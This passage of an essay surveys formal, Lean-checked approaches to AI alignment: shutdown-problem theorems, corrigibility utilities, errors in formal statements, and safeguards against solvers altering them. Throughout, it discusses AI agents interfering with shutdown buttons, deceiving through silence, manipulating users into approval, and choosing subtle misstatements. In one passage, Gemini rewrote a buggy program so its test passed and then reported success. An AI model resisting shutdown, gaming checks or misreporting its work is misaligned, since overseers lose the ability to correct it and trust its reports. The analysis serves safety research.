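In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) leaves human values out and asks which preferences lead an agent to interfere with the shutdown button. The first of three theorems covers agents that meet six conditions, including thinking at least one step ahead, preferring a better chance of a better outcome, and having no objection to tampering as such. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it would rather keep running, and try to cause it if it would rather shut down.

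This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is rare. For example, suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

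The third theorem is about what an agent will give up to interfere. An agent that prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today will sacrifice the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but impatient agents are less useful.

All three theorems could be written in Lean without much dispute over their wording, and they would make a good filter for proposed designs. An agent that supposedly never interferes with the button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and whoever submits it should be able to say which. Thornley found no condition whose violation would clearly make an agent safer while leaving it useful.

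Thornley chose to explore one condition further: completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack a preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, and still lack one if the long run offered 4. An agent that was indifferent between the first two runs would choose the long run once it offered the extra fact. Thornley's later papers, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, develop this idea into POST-agency, in which an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length.

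*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, but treats whether this makes the problem catastrophically difficult as a separate question. The first theorem gives the direction of an agent's effort, but not how likely that effort is to succeed.

Thornley's goal is also narrower than corrigibility. An agent could meet Thornley's three requirements for a solution by shutting down on every command, not interfering with the shutdown button, and doing its job well. It could still lock its programmers out of its code, so that they could never correct its mistakes.

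### Five goals in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, comes closest to a finished specification. In Nayebi's version of the off-switch game, the machine is an assistant that can also send messages. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms that reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, making only true statements, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

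The weights have to be far enough apart that a large gain on the task cannot offset a violation. Suppose they are 12, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The first term is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so acting without approval lowers the score by 24 points. The other four terms can change the score by at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18 points, so the assistant always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant with suitable weights meets all of Soares and colleagues' conditions except the one about successors, which does not arise there.

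A second version covers several rounds, in which the assistant can create copies that inherit its five terms. It allows for some error in what the assistant has learned and how it plans. The theorem bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step.

As printed, this theorem applies to very few assistants. In each further round, a reward counts for less by a factor γ. With weights α₁ to α₅ and a task value of at most B, one of the theorem's conditions implies that

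α₄ > 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

The other conditions on the weights make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ must be below 1/10. The theorem therefore covers only an assistant that values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The bound on failure also grows more than tenfold with each round, and after ten rounds it multiplies the assistant's errors by more than a billion.

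The theorem's guarantee that people will benefit on average is even narrower. It holds only if the lowest expected task value in any safe history equals the highest possible value and there is no error.

Even a perfect assistant of this kind can behave badly. The third term penalizes false statements but not silence, so the assistant could notice a danger that its measure of irreversible effects does not cover, keep quiet, wait for approval and go ahead when the person agrees. Only the task term could give it a reason to mention the danger, but people want corrigibility mainly for cases where that term is wrong. Nayebi proves that a policy can be corrigible by this definition and still harm people on average, and adds the assumption of a vigilant overseer to rule this out.

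Soares and colleagues had warned against explicit penalties for deception ten years earlier. They expected an agent that gains from misleading its programmers to look for methods the penalty does not cover, and silence is one such method.

### What an automated researcher would need

Researchers disagree about what a corrigible agent must do, so nobody could write "find a corrigible agent" in Lean today and expect the field to accept the answer. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, rejects the third of the original conditions and proposes AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues objected that such a system might threaten people to get them to press the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses another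 model, in which every possible act includes an instruction to shut down or not, and has its own list of requirements.

If researchers did agree on one definition, a solver could submit a design for an agent together with a proof that the design meets it. The definition would have to require useful work, since an agent that is always off never resists anything. It would also have to specify how much of its resources the agent should spend on ensuring obedience, and someone would have to choose that amount. Soares and colleagues point out that their fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because making every new machine obey shutdown commands takes time that the agent could spend on its task. An agent that had to put obedience above everything else might spend most of its resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

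Somebody also has to define shutdown. This is easy for a program on one computer, but an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped operating all the cranes. An agent that first made the site safe would have to keep running for hours after the shutdown command.

A set of conditions that together exclude the known failures seems more realistic for now. Small models of most of these failures already exist. A design would have to leave the button alone when blocking it is easy, make a reasonable effort to ensure that the machinery obeys, and ignore the arm and the coin. It would also have to warn people about dangers it notices, avoid manipulating them even while it cures cancer, and let programmers change its code. The solver should have to prove each condition for a whole class of situations, because otherwise a design could contain a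 special rule for each example.

A design could meet all of these conditions and still fail in a way that nobody has thought of, just as utility indifference removes the incentive to spend resources on blocking the button but fails in the coin example. Researchers could therefore also ask AI systems to find a small situation where a design meets every condition and still does something objectionable. Lean can check what the design would do in that situation. People have to judge whether the behavior is objectionable, but that takes a few minutes for an example as small as the arm and the coin. Researchers can then add a condition to the list to rule out each new failure.

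## Errors in formal statements, and how Lean projects guard against them

A list of conditions for corrigibility would help an automated researcher only if the Lean version meant what people intended. Alignment theory has too few formal statements to show how often people get them wrong, so the best evidence comes from mathematics. The May 2026 version of *Formal Conjectures* described 2,615 statements, 1,029 of them open conjectures. By then, contributors had corrected 291 misstatements, or about one for every nine statements, even though people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

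| Where the error arose | Kind of error | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresenting the original, for example by dropping an assumption | 140 | 48% |
| Translation into Lean | Misunderstanding how Lean defines an object or operation | 103 | 35% |
| Translation into Lean | Syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Original text | Leaving a convention unstated | 23 | 8% |
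| Original text | Misreporting an earlier version of the problem | 15 | 5% |
| Original text | A mathematical mistake | 1 | 0.3% |

About 87% of the corrected errors therefore arose in translating originals that were accurate and explicit. Alignment theory would probably have a larger share of its errors in the lower half of the table, because its originals are much less settled than a published problem in number theory.

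### Small differences that change a problem

One of the corrected definitions was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + 3x. It required

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met this definition. Any theorem about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none. The corrected line stops at the highest power:

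```
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Subtraction causes similar trouble. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a specification for an AI agent requires "budget − spent ≥ 0", with both amounts as natural numbers. This rule permits any amount of spending, though it looks right to anyone who reads it as ordinary arithmetic. An agent that spends $5,000 from a budget of $100 complies, because 100 − 5,000 is 0.

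A hard problem can become trivially false when its formal statement leaves out an unstated convention. One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some number from one set plus some number from the other must be composite. Green meant this for large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 up. At N = 1, both sets contain only the number 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture also fails at n = 1, for a reason unrelated to its purpose.

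The one mathematical mistake was in the published text of a problem by Erdős. Given any positive ε and C, the solver has to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are greater than εn, a + b is greater than n + C log n, and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. If ε is below 1, there is a trivial solution: choose a large n and set a = b = n, which makes both products n! × n!. With C = 10 and n = 100, for example, a + b is 200, which is above the lower limit of about 146. The corrected version concerns small ε and also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. With C′ = 20, this upper limit is about 192, which rules out a = b = 100.

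An AI system exposed a misreported problem by solving it too easily. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a colouring must give joined points different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points could need ℵ₂ colours even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀ colours. A 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most", and a draft for the collection required exactly ℵ₀ colours.

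AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial solution to the draft. To see why one exists, take any part with ℵ₁ points and colour it with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must cover ℵ₁ points, because ℵ₀ colours that each covered at most ℵ₀ points would cover at most ℵ₀ points in total. No two points of that colour are joined, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points that needs one colour, not ℵ₀. The answer to the draft is therefore no, but this does not help answer the question Erdős and Hajnal asked.

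### What provers find and what they miss

*Formal Conjectures* now uses provers to check its statements. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and people inspect any proof or disproof it finds. Most of these reveal misstatements. The collection also includes easy special cases of hard conjectures, because these cases are known to be true and a disproof of one points to a faulty definition.

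Tsoukalas and colleagues had the same experience with two of the nine Erdős problems that their system solved. Both problems used the word "density", which in the Lean versions meant natural density, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows. This limit does not exist for some sets, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1. They make up about 11% of the numbers up to 9,999, but about 56% of the numbers up to 19,999. The share keeps swinging between these values as N grows, so the set has no natural density, although it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

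In one of the problems, the choice of density changed the answer. Suppose the sums of two members of a set A have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. The system proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system then proved that the answer is yes for upper density. Both proofs were correct, but anyone who relied on the first would have had the wrong answer to the question Erdős probably meant.

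Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system solved another of Green's problems for real-valued functions, but Green told them that he meant complex-valued ones. They found a candidate counterexample numerically, and the system then proved that it settled the intended version.

The researchers also had a Gemini-based agent translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. Their prover first had to prove test lemmas confirming that each formal definition gave the first few terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the 44 conjectures the system solved and found them correctly stated.

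Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI later used all 492 statements for *OEIS Open* without reviewing them again, and general-purpose models settled many more. After he announced the results on a mailing list for people who study integer sequences (*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski 2026), readers quickly found two false disproofs. One conjecture was that a sequence has a defined value for every positive integer, but the Lean version also included 0, and a model disproved it at n = 0. The other disproof concerned the wrong sequence because the translating agent had confused two catalogue entries.

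Test lemmas would not necessarily catch either error. A sequence can have the right first terms even though the conjecture about it covers the wrong range of n. The test also passes if an agent takes the expected terms from the wrong catalogue entry. Translating the accepted proof back into ordinary language worked better for the error at n = 0. The AI system that did the translation noticed that 0 is not positive and that the original conjecture was still open.

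Adamczewski recommends being suspicious of any conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. The two false disproofs cost about $1 and less than 50 cents. A low cost is a useful warning sign, but successful attempts cost only $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, so the rule probably also flags many correct solutions.

A misstatement that leaves a problem hard will not show up this way. Reviewers audited 100 statements drawn at random from those in *Formal Conjectures* not marked as open problems, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The other seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, so a prover could work on them for months without giving anyone a reason to recheck the statements.

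Some errors are harmless. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 had an assumption that was not in the source, but the AI system's proof never used it, so the proof also covered the original problem. Even a statement that people vetted in advance can be disputed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians disagreed about whether the formal statement of the forced Navier–Stokes result matched the informal problem.

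### Protecting the statement from the solver

An AI system can also change a correct statement while it works. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by experienced users of proof assistants, gives an example from ordinary programming. They gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly while writing the test, ran the test on its own version and reported that the test had passed.

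In *OEIS Open*, the models had full access to their own copy of Lean, so they could have tampered with its library or with the statement they had to prove. Adamczewski therefore split the work between three isolated environments without network access. The model writes its proof in the first, and only the text of the proof leaves it. A clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in the second, which is kept separate because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. In the third, a checker called SafeVerify compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement.

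SafeVerify requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match the trusted copy, except for blanks that the solver had to fill. It also runs everything through a fresh copy of the kernel, since Lean code can otherwise insert results that the kernel has never checked. It rejects any proof that uses axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. One of these is the axiom of choice, which makes it possible to prove that something exists without giving a way to construct it. Anyone who needs a runnable algorithm must therefore require one in the statement.

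Comparator, the official Lean tool for the same job, gave nearly the same results. It confirmed all but five of the 147 solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 that SafeVerify had accepted, and those five were for conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. These changes brought the model's total to 144.

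The blanks need protection too. Suppose a problem is written in Lean as

1 / 2 * 2 = ___

and the solver has to fill in the answer. With natural numbers, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, so the answer is 0. With fractions, it is 1. The solver could choose either, because the answer determines which kind of number Lean uses. *Formal Conjectures* now fixes the kind of number in advance. But if a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver might still enter "the smallest number with this property" and prove that this is correct. Lean cannot tell that the answer is useless, so someone has to read it.

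These tools depend on the kernel, and kernels have bugs. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an exploit in Lean's kernel that developers have since fixed. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 74 closed and 9 open bug reports about proofs of false statements in Agda, another proof assistant. A capable system that found one such bug could "prove" any theorem. Still, developers can fix a kernel bug once for every project, while any new theorem may be misstated.

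### A proposal for alignment theory

The mathematician who asked for funding on Manifund wants to combine these safeguards in a public collection of mathematical work on AI safety. Candidates include quantilizers, logical induction (an account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them) and the work of the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Each entry would go through several steps:

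| Step | Who does it | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Short article with only the definitions and theorem statements, in ordinary mathematical language | A person | Ambiguities and missing assumptions in the source |
| Notes on any differences from the source | A person | Changes that readers would otherwise overlook |
| Target file in Lean, with most proofs left blank | A person | Mismatches with the short article, when readers compare the two |
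| Sanity-check lemmas in the target file | A person | Definitions that nothing satisfies, or that allow too much |
| Solution file with the proofs | Mostly AI systems | False theorems and gaps in the original proofs |
| Comparison of the two files | Comparator | Altered statements, altered definitions and extra axioms |

The lemmas are the only step that tests a definition by using it. For the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes a list of probabilities that add up to one, a suitable lemma would be:

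```
example : ∃ p : Fin 2 → ℝ, (∀ i, 0 ≤ p i) ∧ ∑ i, p i = 1 :=
  ⟨fun _ => 1/2, fun _ => by norm_num, by norm_num [Fin.sum_univ_two]⟩
```

It gives two situations a probability of 1/2 each and confirms that they meet the theorem's assumptions. If the target file mistakenly required negative probabilities, nobody could prove the corresponding lemma, and the author would discover the error before any AI system started work. Similarly, a lemma stating that all of a quantilizer's probabilities are at least 0 would reveal the error in the printed definition, which can give an action a probability of −8.99.

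The proposal would also allow the author to leave a definition blank if the lemmas and theorems around it fix its meaning well enough. This is risky. Suppose the file leaves the quantilizer's distribution blank and requires only that its probabilities are non-negative, add up to one and never exceed the base probabilities divided by q. A solver could fill the blank with the base distribution, which meets all three requirements but does no optimizing.

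The method suits theorems with short statements and long proofs. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) divides the work differently for research papers in economics and computation. A language model writes the Lean code, and people use a language model to help them check that each formal statement matches the paper's claim. This saves effort and is probably good enough when the model has no reason to mislead anyone. The Manifund proposal is meant for more capable systems that might have a reason to.

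A comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the best reason for the extra work. The commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are their own and hopefully random. A random mistake often makes a statement obviously false or far too easy, and a prover then exposes it. A deceptive AI system could choose an error that keeps the theorem hard to prove and leaves every sanity-check lemma true.

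Nobody knows how often people would notice such an error. The Manifund proposal suggests testing this, with and without AI assistance, if time allows. An experimenter could plant subtle errors in some correct statements, leave others unchanged, and count the errors reviewers miss and the correct statements they reject. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* suggests that reviewers would miss many, since at least 14% of the statements in its sample had passed expert review with errors that nobody had tried to hide.

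The proposal's requested budget ranged from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six. The smaller sum is about a twentieth of what Resolution spent on formalizing Hironaka's theorem. In late July 2026, the project had no bids, and it does not seem to have received funding since. No files seem to have been published since then either. The proposal's other ideas therefore also remain untested. These include bounties for formal proofs and a service that would restate AI systems' mathematical results by hand before accepting them.

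### A utility theorem with a faulty axiom

A Lean proof that already exists shows why these checks matter for alignment. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, a foundation of decision theory from the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes, such as winning a car or winning cash. It assumes that these preferences meet four conditions:

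- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

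By the theorem, some utility function u represents the preferences, meaning that the decision maker always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes x. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

Li's printed version of continuity requires p to be strictly better than r, but mistakenly allows q to be exactly as good as p. Suppose that someone prefers a car to some cash, and let p and q both be getting the car for sure and r be getting the cash for sure. The printed condition then requires some gamble between the car and the cash to be strictly better than getting the car for sure, but independence implies that every such gamble is worse. For example, if the car has utility 1 and the cash 0, a gamble with a 90% chance of the car has utility 0.9.

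Only a decision maker who is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore meet all the printed conditions, and any constant utility function represents those preferences. The Lean code in the paper has the same condition, so Lean could accept a correct proof of a theorem that covers only this case. The error occurs exactly at the boundary, where q is as good as p, although the abstract claims "greater precision at decision boundaries".

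The easy fix is to apply continuity only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r. Trying to prove a sanity-check lemma, such as one stating that someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the car to the cash meets all the conditions, would have revealed the problem, because no such lemma can be proved with the printed axioms. Comparator could not have helped, because the mistake was in the statement itself.

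Li also presents the work as a foundation for AI alignment and suggests that developers could use it to build systems that "provably adhere to principles of rational choice". Even the corrected theorem would not be enough for this, because it assumes that a decision maker's preferences meet the four conditions. A developer would still have to prove that a particular AI system meets them. The theorem also does not restrict the system's goals, so a system whose only goal was to avoid shutdown could meet all four conditions.

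It is also unclear whether developers should want a system to satisfy these axioms. Li acknowledges that people's choices often violate independence, so there may be no utility function that represents what a user wants. Thornley deliberately gives up completeness in work on the shutdown problem.

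## How much of alignment survives formalization

The main attempts to turn part of alignment into a machine-checkable target compare as follows.

| Attempt | Informal aim | Formal statement | What a checker can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Surprisingly good performance always has an explanation | With advice, a fast verifier accepts every circuit that has property P; no advice makes it accept 99% of random circuits | A refutation in Lean; for a proposed verifier, only its results on test circuits | Whether the advice explains anything, and whether circuits can stand in for trained networks |
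| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Estimate how often a network fails without waiting for failures | A score for error and computing time on random networks | The score | Whether the method is mechanistic, and whether it would work for trained networks and rare events |
| Debate | Honesty wins even if the judge could not do the work alone | Limits on the chance of a wrong verdict, with human judgment as an oracle | That the limits follow from the rules | Whether human judgments are right, and whether training finds the honest strategy |
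| Singular learning theory | Predict how training shapes a network's behaviour | Formulas for Bayesian learning that depend on Hironaka's theorem | Hironaka's theorem, and eventually the formulas | Whether real training follows the formulas, and what behaviour to aim for |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A system's effects stay within safe limits | The system meets a specification in a world model | The certificate | Whether the model and the specification are right, and whether the proof describes the system in use |
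| Quantilizers | Pursue a goal without extreme side effects | Expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | The inequality | Whether the base distribution is safe |
| Corrigibility | A system accepts correction and shutdown | Conditions on an agent's choices in a small game | That a design meets the conditions | Whether the conditions cover what people mean by correction |

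None of the seven statements defines what people value. A debate protocol leaves that to the judge, and the quantilizer theorem covers any hidden cost without identifying it. In guaranteed safe AI, whoever writes the specification has to decide what people value before the proof begins.

The attempts differ most in whether people want the checked result for its own sake. A tank's owner wants the temperature to stay within its limits and does not care how a solver found the certificate, so an unexpected solution is as good as an expected one. The Alignment Research Center, however, wants a verifier for the no-coincidence conjecture only as a sign that networks have explanations, so an unexpected solution could be worthless.

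The amount of human judgment that remains after formalization also varies. For the tank, an engineer can dispute the equation and each number separately. For corrigibility, people still have to decide whether a list of conditions captures openness to correction, which is most of the original question.

### How people evaluate each kind of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether some measurement improved. In normal science, people also have to interpret experiments and check mathematics, and they have a good record of agreeing on the results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

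Work on machine-checkable targets falls into more than one of these categories. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, because people were fairly good at checking proofs even before proof assistants, but he lists attempts to formalize agency, reasoning under logical uncertainty and defence against backdoors as conceptual research. It is therefore easy to evaluate a Lean proof but not the choice of what to prove. A score in the White-Box Estimation Challenge is a number that goes up, but deciding whether the winning method is mechanistic is conceptual work.

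Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on the tests available, not the kind of thinking involved. Einstein needed great conceptual insight to develop relativity, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not call it conceptual research. A definition can also become easier to evaluate when there is a way to test it. Utility indifference looked promising until Soares and colleagues worked out what it implied in an example with an agent, a coin and a mechanical arm.

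Such tests are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. A person can usually confirm a flaw that an AI reviewer finds in a definition, but has no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing when the reviewer finds no gaps.

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual work that nobody can test when it is needed. He is cautiously optimistic that major advances of this kind are not required for a nearer goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system could then help with the rest.

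### Definitions as the bottleneck

Better provers may not help much if the hard part is choosing the definitions. A commenter on *Why theorems?*, a forum post defending theory in alignment, wrote that nobody yet knows which theorems to prove, and that formulating the right one is probably harder than proving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems needed only a few pages of proof. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

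Suppose a researcher asks for a function that takes a description of the world and returns the best available action. A trivial solution is to try every action and return the one with the best outcome. A prover could confirm this solution immediately, but the function is far too slow to use, and it is also the unrestrained maximizer that quantilizers were meant to replace. If the researcher added a limit on computing time, the task would be to build a very powerful AI system, and the statement would still not specify what counts as best.

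One reply is that researchers learn from definitions that fail, and provers expose the failures sooner. The Alignment Research Center learned from its first circuit drafts that ordinary random circuits tend to ignore their inputs. Hilton and colleagues might have dropped their formal substitute for "mechanistic" much earlier if they had had a strong AI prover at the start. But a prover helps in this way only when a conjecture is false. The function that tries every action meets its specification, so a prover will never find a counterexample.

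A more optimistic reply, the Simple Alignment Solution Assumption, holds that problems such as corrigibility have solutions as simple as expected utility theory, once someone finds the right mathematical language. Theorems would determine each solution almost uniquely, and experts could recognize it within a few days even if it took years to find. AI systems could then propose many candidates, and people could choose among them.

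The search itself could go wrong. Suppose an AI system searches for mathematical structures with many useful theorems, and counts a theorem as useful if it often helps to prove or disprove random statements. A structure with contradictory axioms would get the highest score.

The history of corrigibility also counts against the assumption. Researchers have proposed formal definitions for more than a decade and still disagree about whether a corrigible system may want to be shut down. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals barely more often than chance, although those proposals were research plans, not definitions. Expected utility theory, one of the models for a simple solution, shows that a definition can be mathematically natural without being safe. It is short, nearly unique and easy to recognize, yet Thornley's theorems imply that agents who follow it will usually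 have a reason to interfere with their shutdown button.

This dispute affects how quickly alignment research could speed up. Some researchers and forecasters expect its productivity to rise with AI capabilities, so that most of the work happens in a critical period of six to twelve months. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues instead that automation faces structural barriers. If the need for good definitions is one of them, people would do better to work on stating the problems before that period begins.

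### Values in a fixed specification

Some critics doubt that anyone could write the most important definitions. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three problems from philosophy to argue that a fixed specification of human values is not enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned.

David Hume observed that facts alone do not establish what ought to be. A record of someone choosing one answer over another looks the same whether they acted on a deep conviction or misread the question. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no utility function could represent all of them. A widely used AI system also changes the world for which people wrote its specification, and with it the meaning of the words they used.

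Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For example, if developers keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into one score, the system must still weigh them to choose an action, and data about people's past choices cannot determine the weights. Even if the developers settled the weights, the objectives could change meaning as people used the system.

Suppose a formal rule requires an assistant to have the user's recorded approval before any irreversible action, and Lean confirms that the assistant's program follows it. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that builds emotional rapport until users approve things they would otherwise have refused. If the program did this, it would still follow the rule, but the approval would no longer protect the user.

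Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. Retraining every few months only replaces one fixed specification with a newer one. Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them. Spizzirri also concedes that the argument does not rule out every fixed specification.

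This argument does not affect the many parts of alignment that don't involve values. The no-coincidence conjecture is about circuits, and an estimator's error doesn't depend on what people want. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring. Such tools include the firewalls and other security software that Britain's Safeguarded AI programme now funds.

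Researchers have to specify values when they combine the formalized parts. Estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a catastrophe detector, and the Alignment Research Center still lacks a function that scores how good an outcome is.

Corrigibility could offer a way around this, because developers would formalize people's power to correct the system without formalizing their values. The inequality in the off-switch game holds whatever the system believes about the value u of its action. Spizzirri objects that models of this type allow uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but still assume that there is one. If a person finds an action neither better than, worse than, nor equal to doing nothing, there is no u to compare with 0, and the inequality does not apply. A rule that the system must shut down when someone presses a button avoids this objection, because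 it needs a definition of shutdown but no utility function.

Spizzirri's alternative would also be very hard to verify. If a system's values and the concepts behind them could both change, nobody could prove in advance which limits it would respect. Developers could keep some limits fixed, but those limits would be a fixed specification.

### Solving the visible problems first

Solving a formally stated problem might also do harm. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved. They may allow deployment despite problems they do not understand. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

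Suppose an AI company will deploy a system once every problem its leaders understand looks solved, and a problem they don't understand (an "illegible" problem) needs five more years of work. If researchers solve the legible problems in two years, the company will deploy three years too early. If they take five, it will deploy with everything solved. Dai concludes that work on very legible problems can have low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

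Dai avoided examples in the original post because readers would probably dismiss a truly illegible problem as not real. A follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists several. One is that AI systems need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research. Another is that advanced AI could make coordination so easy that wealth and power become highly concentrated.

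Formal targets fit Dai's description of legible problems well. Company leaders who cannot read Lean still know the difference between "proved" and "open".

Some readers doubted that leaders would wait for solutions. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, solving the known problems makes the deployed systems safer without bringing deployment forward. Dai answers this kind of objection by limiting the argument to the problems that do delay deployment.

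Dai also mentions Paul Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve a legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. Aligning today's models could teach researchers what they need to know to align much stronger ones. Another reader pointed out that legibility is a matter of degree, so working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to make it clearer. A third suggested that most of the philosophical problems could wait until people had a corrigible AI system, since they could still correct its mistakes.

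Formal work could support either side of this dispute. The phrase "provably corrigible" might reassure people who never read the theorem's conditions, one of which excludes almost any assistant that plans ahead. But a proved limit can also make an obscure worry definite, as Li and colleagues' theorem about the limits of debate did with obfuscated arguments. If Dai is right, such impossibility results are among the most valuable things a prover could produce, because they give leaders a clear reason to wait.

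### Proofs that nobody understands

An AI system might also prove the right theorem in a way that teaches people very little. Bessis opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis contrasts official mathematics, in which people derive theorems from axioms, with the intuition they use to find and understand those theorems. The profession mainly rewards hard theorems and gives little credit for definitions or explanations. AI systems could therefore take over the theorem proving that the profession rewards while adding little to the understanding that Bessis values most.

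Alignment researchers want theory partly to learn why a training method works and when it would stop working. A proof of several million lines, like the one Bhatt and Kollár released, might confirm that a method works under certain assumptions without helping anyone understand why it works or when it would fail.

The Alignment Research Center's plan does not require people to read the explanations, because algorithms would use them. If an estimator gives a reliable upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe, developers can act on that bound without following the calculation.

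Resolution also needs only a verdict when it uses theory as a filter. Its founders value even a "pseudo-proof", an argument that falls short of a proof, as highly as hundreds of experiments.

People need to understand more when an assumption fails. They can get some of that understanding mechanically, by weakening each assumption and trying to prove the theorem again. If an engineer raises the limit on the tank's disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2, the proof that the temperature stays in the original range fails, which shows that the limit matters. But a researcher could not learn from this test which idea to try next. Hilton and colleagues, for example, still had to study their Lean-checked counterexample closely. People therefore need understanding most when choosing the direction of research, and much less when accepting a certificate.

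### Targets that are measured but not formal

Strong evidence is sometimes enough without a proof. A commenter on *Why theorems?* would be comfortable switching on an AI system that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture were true, even without a proof. The main alternative to formal targets relies entirely on evidence, because researchers choose tests of a real model's behaviour and AI agents try to improve the scores.

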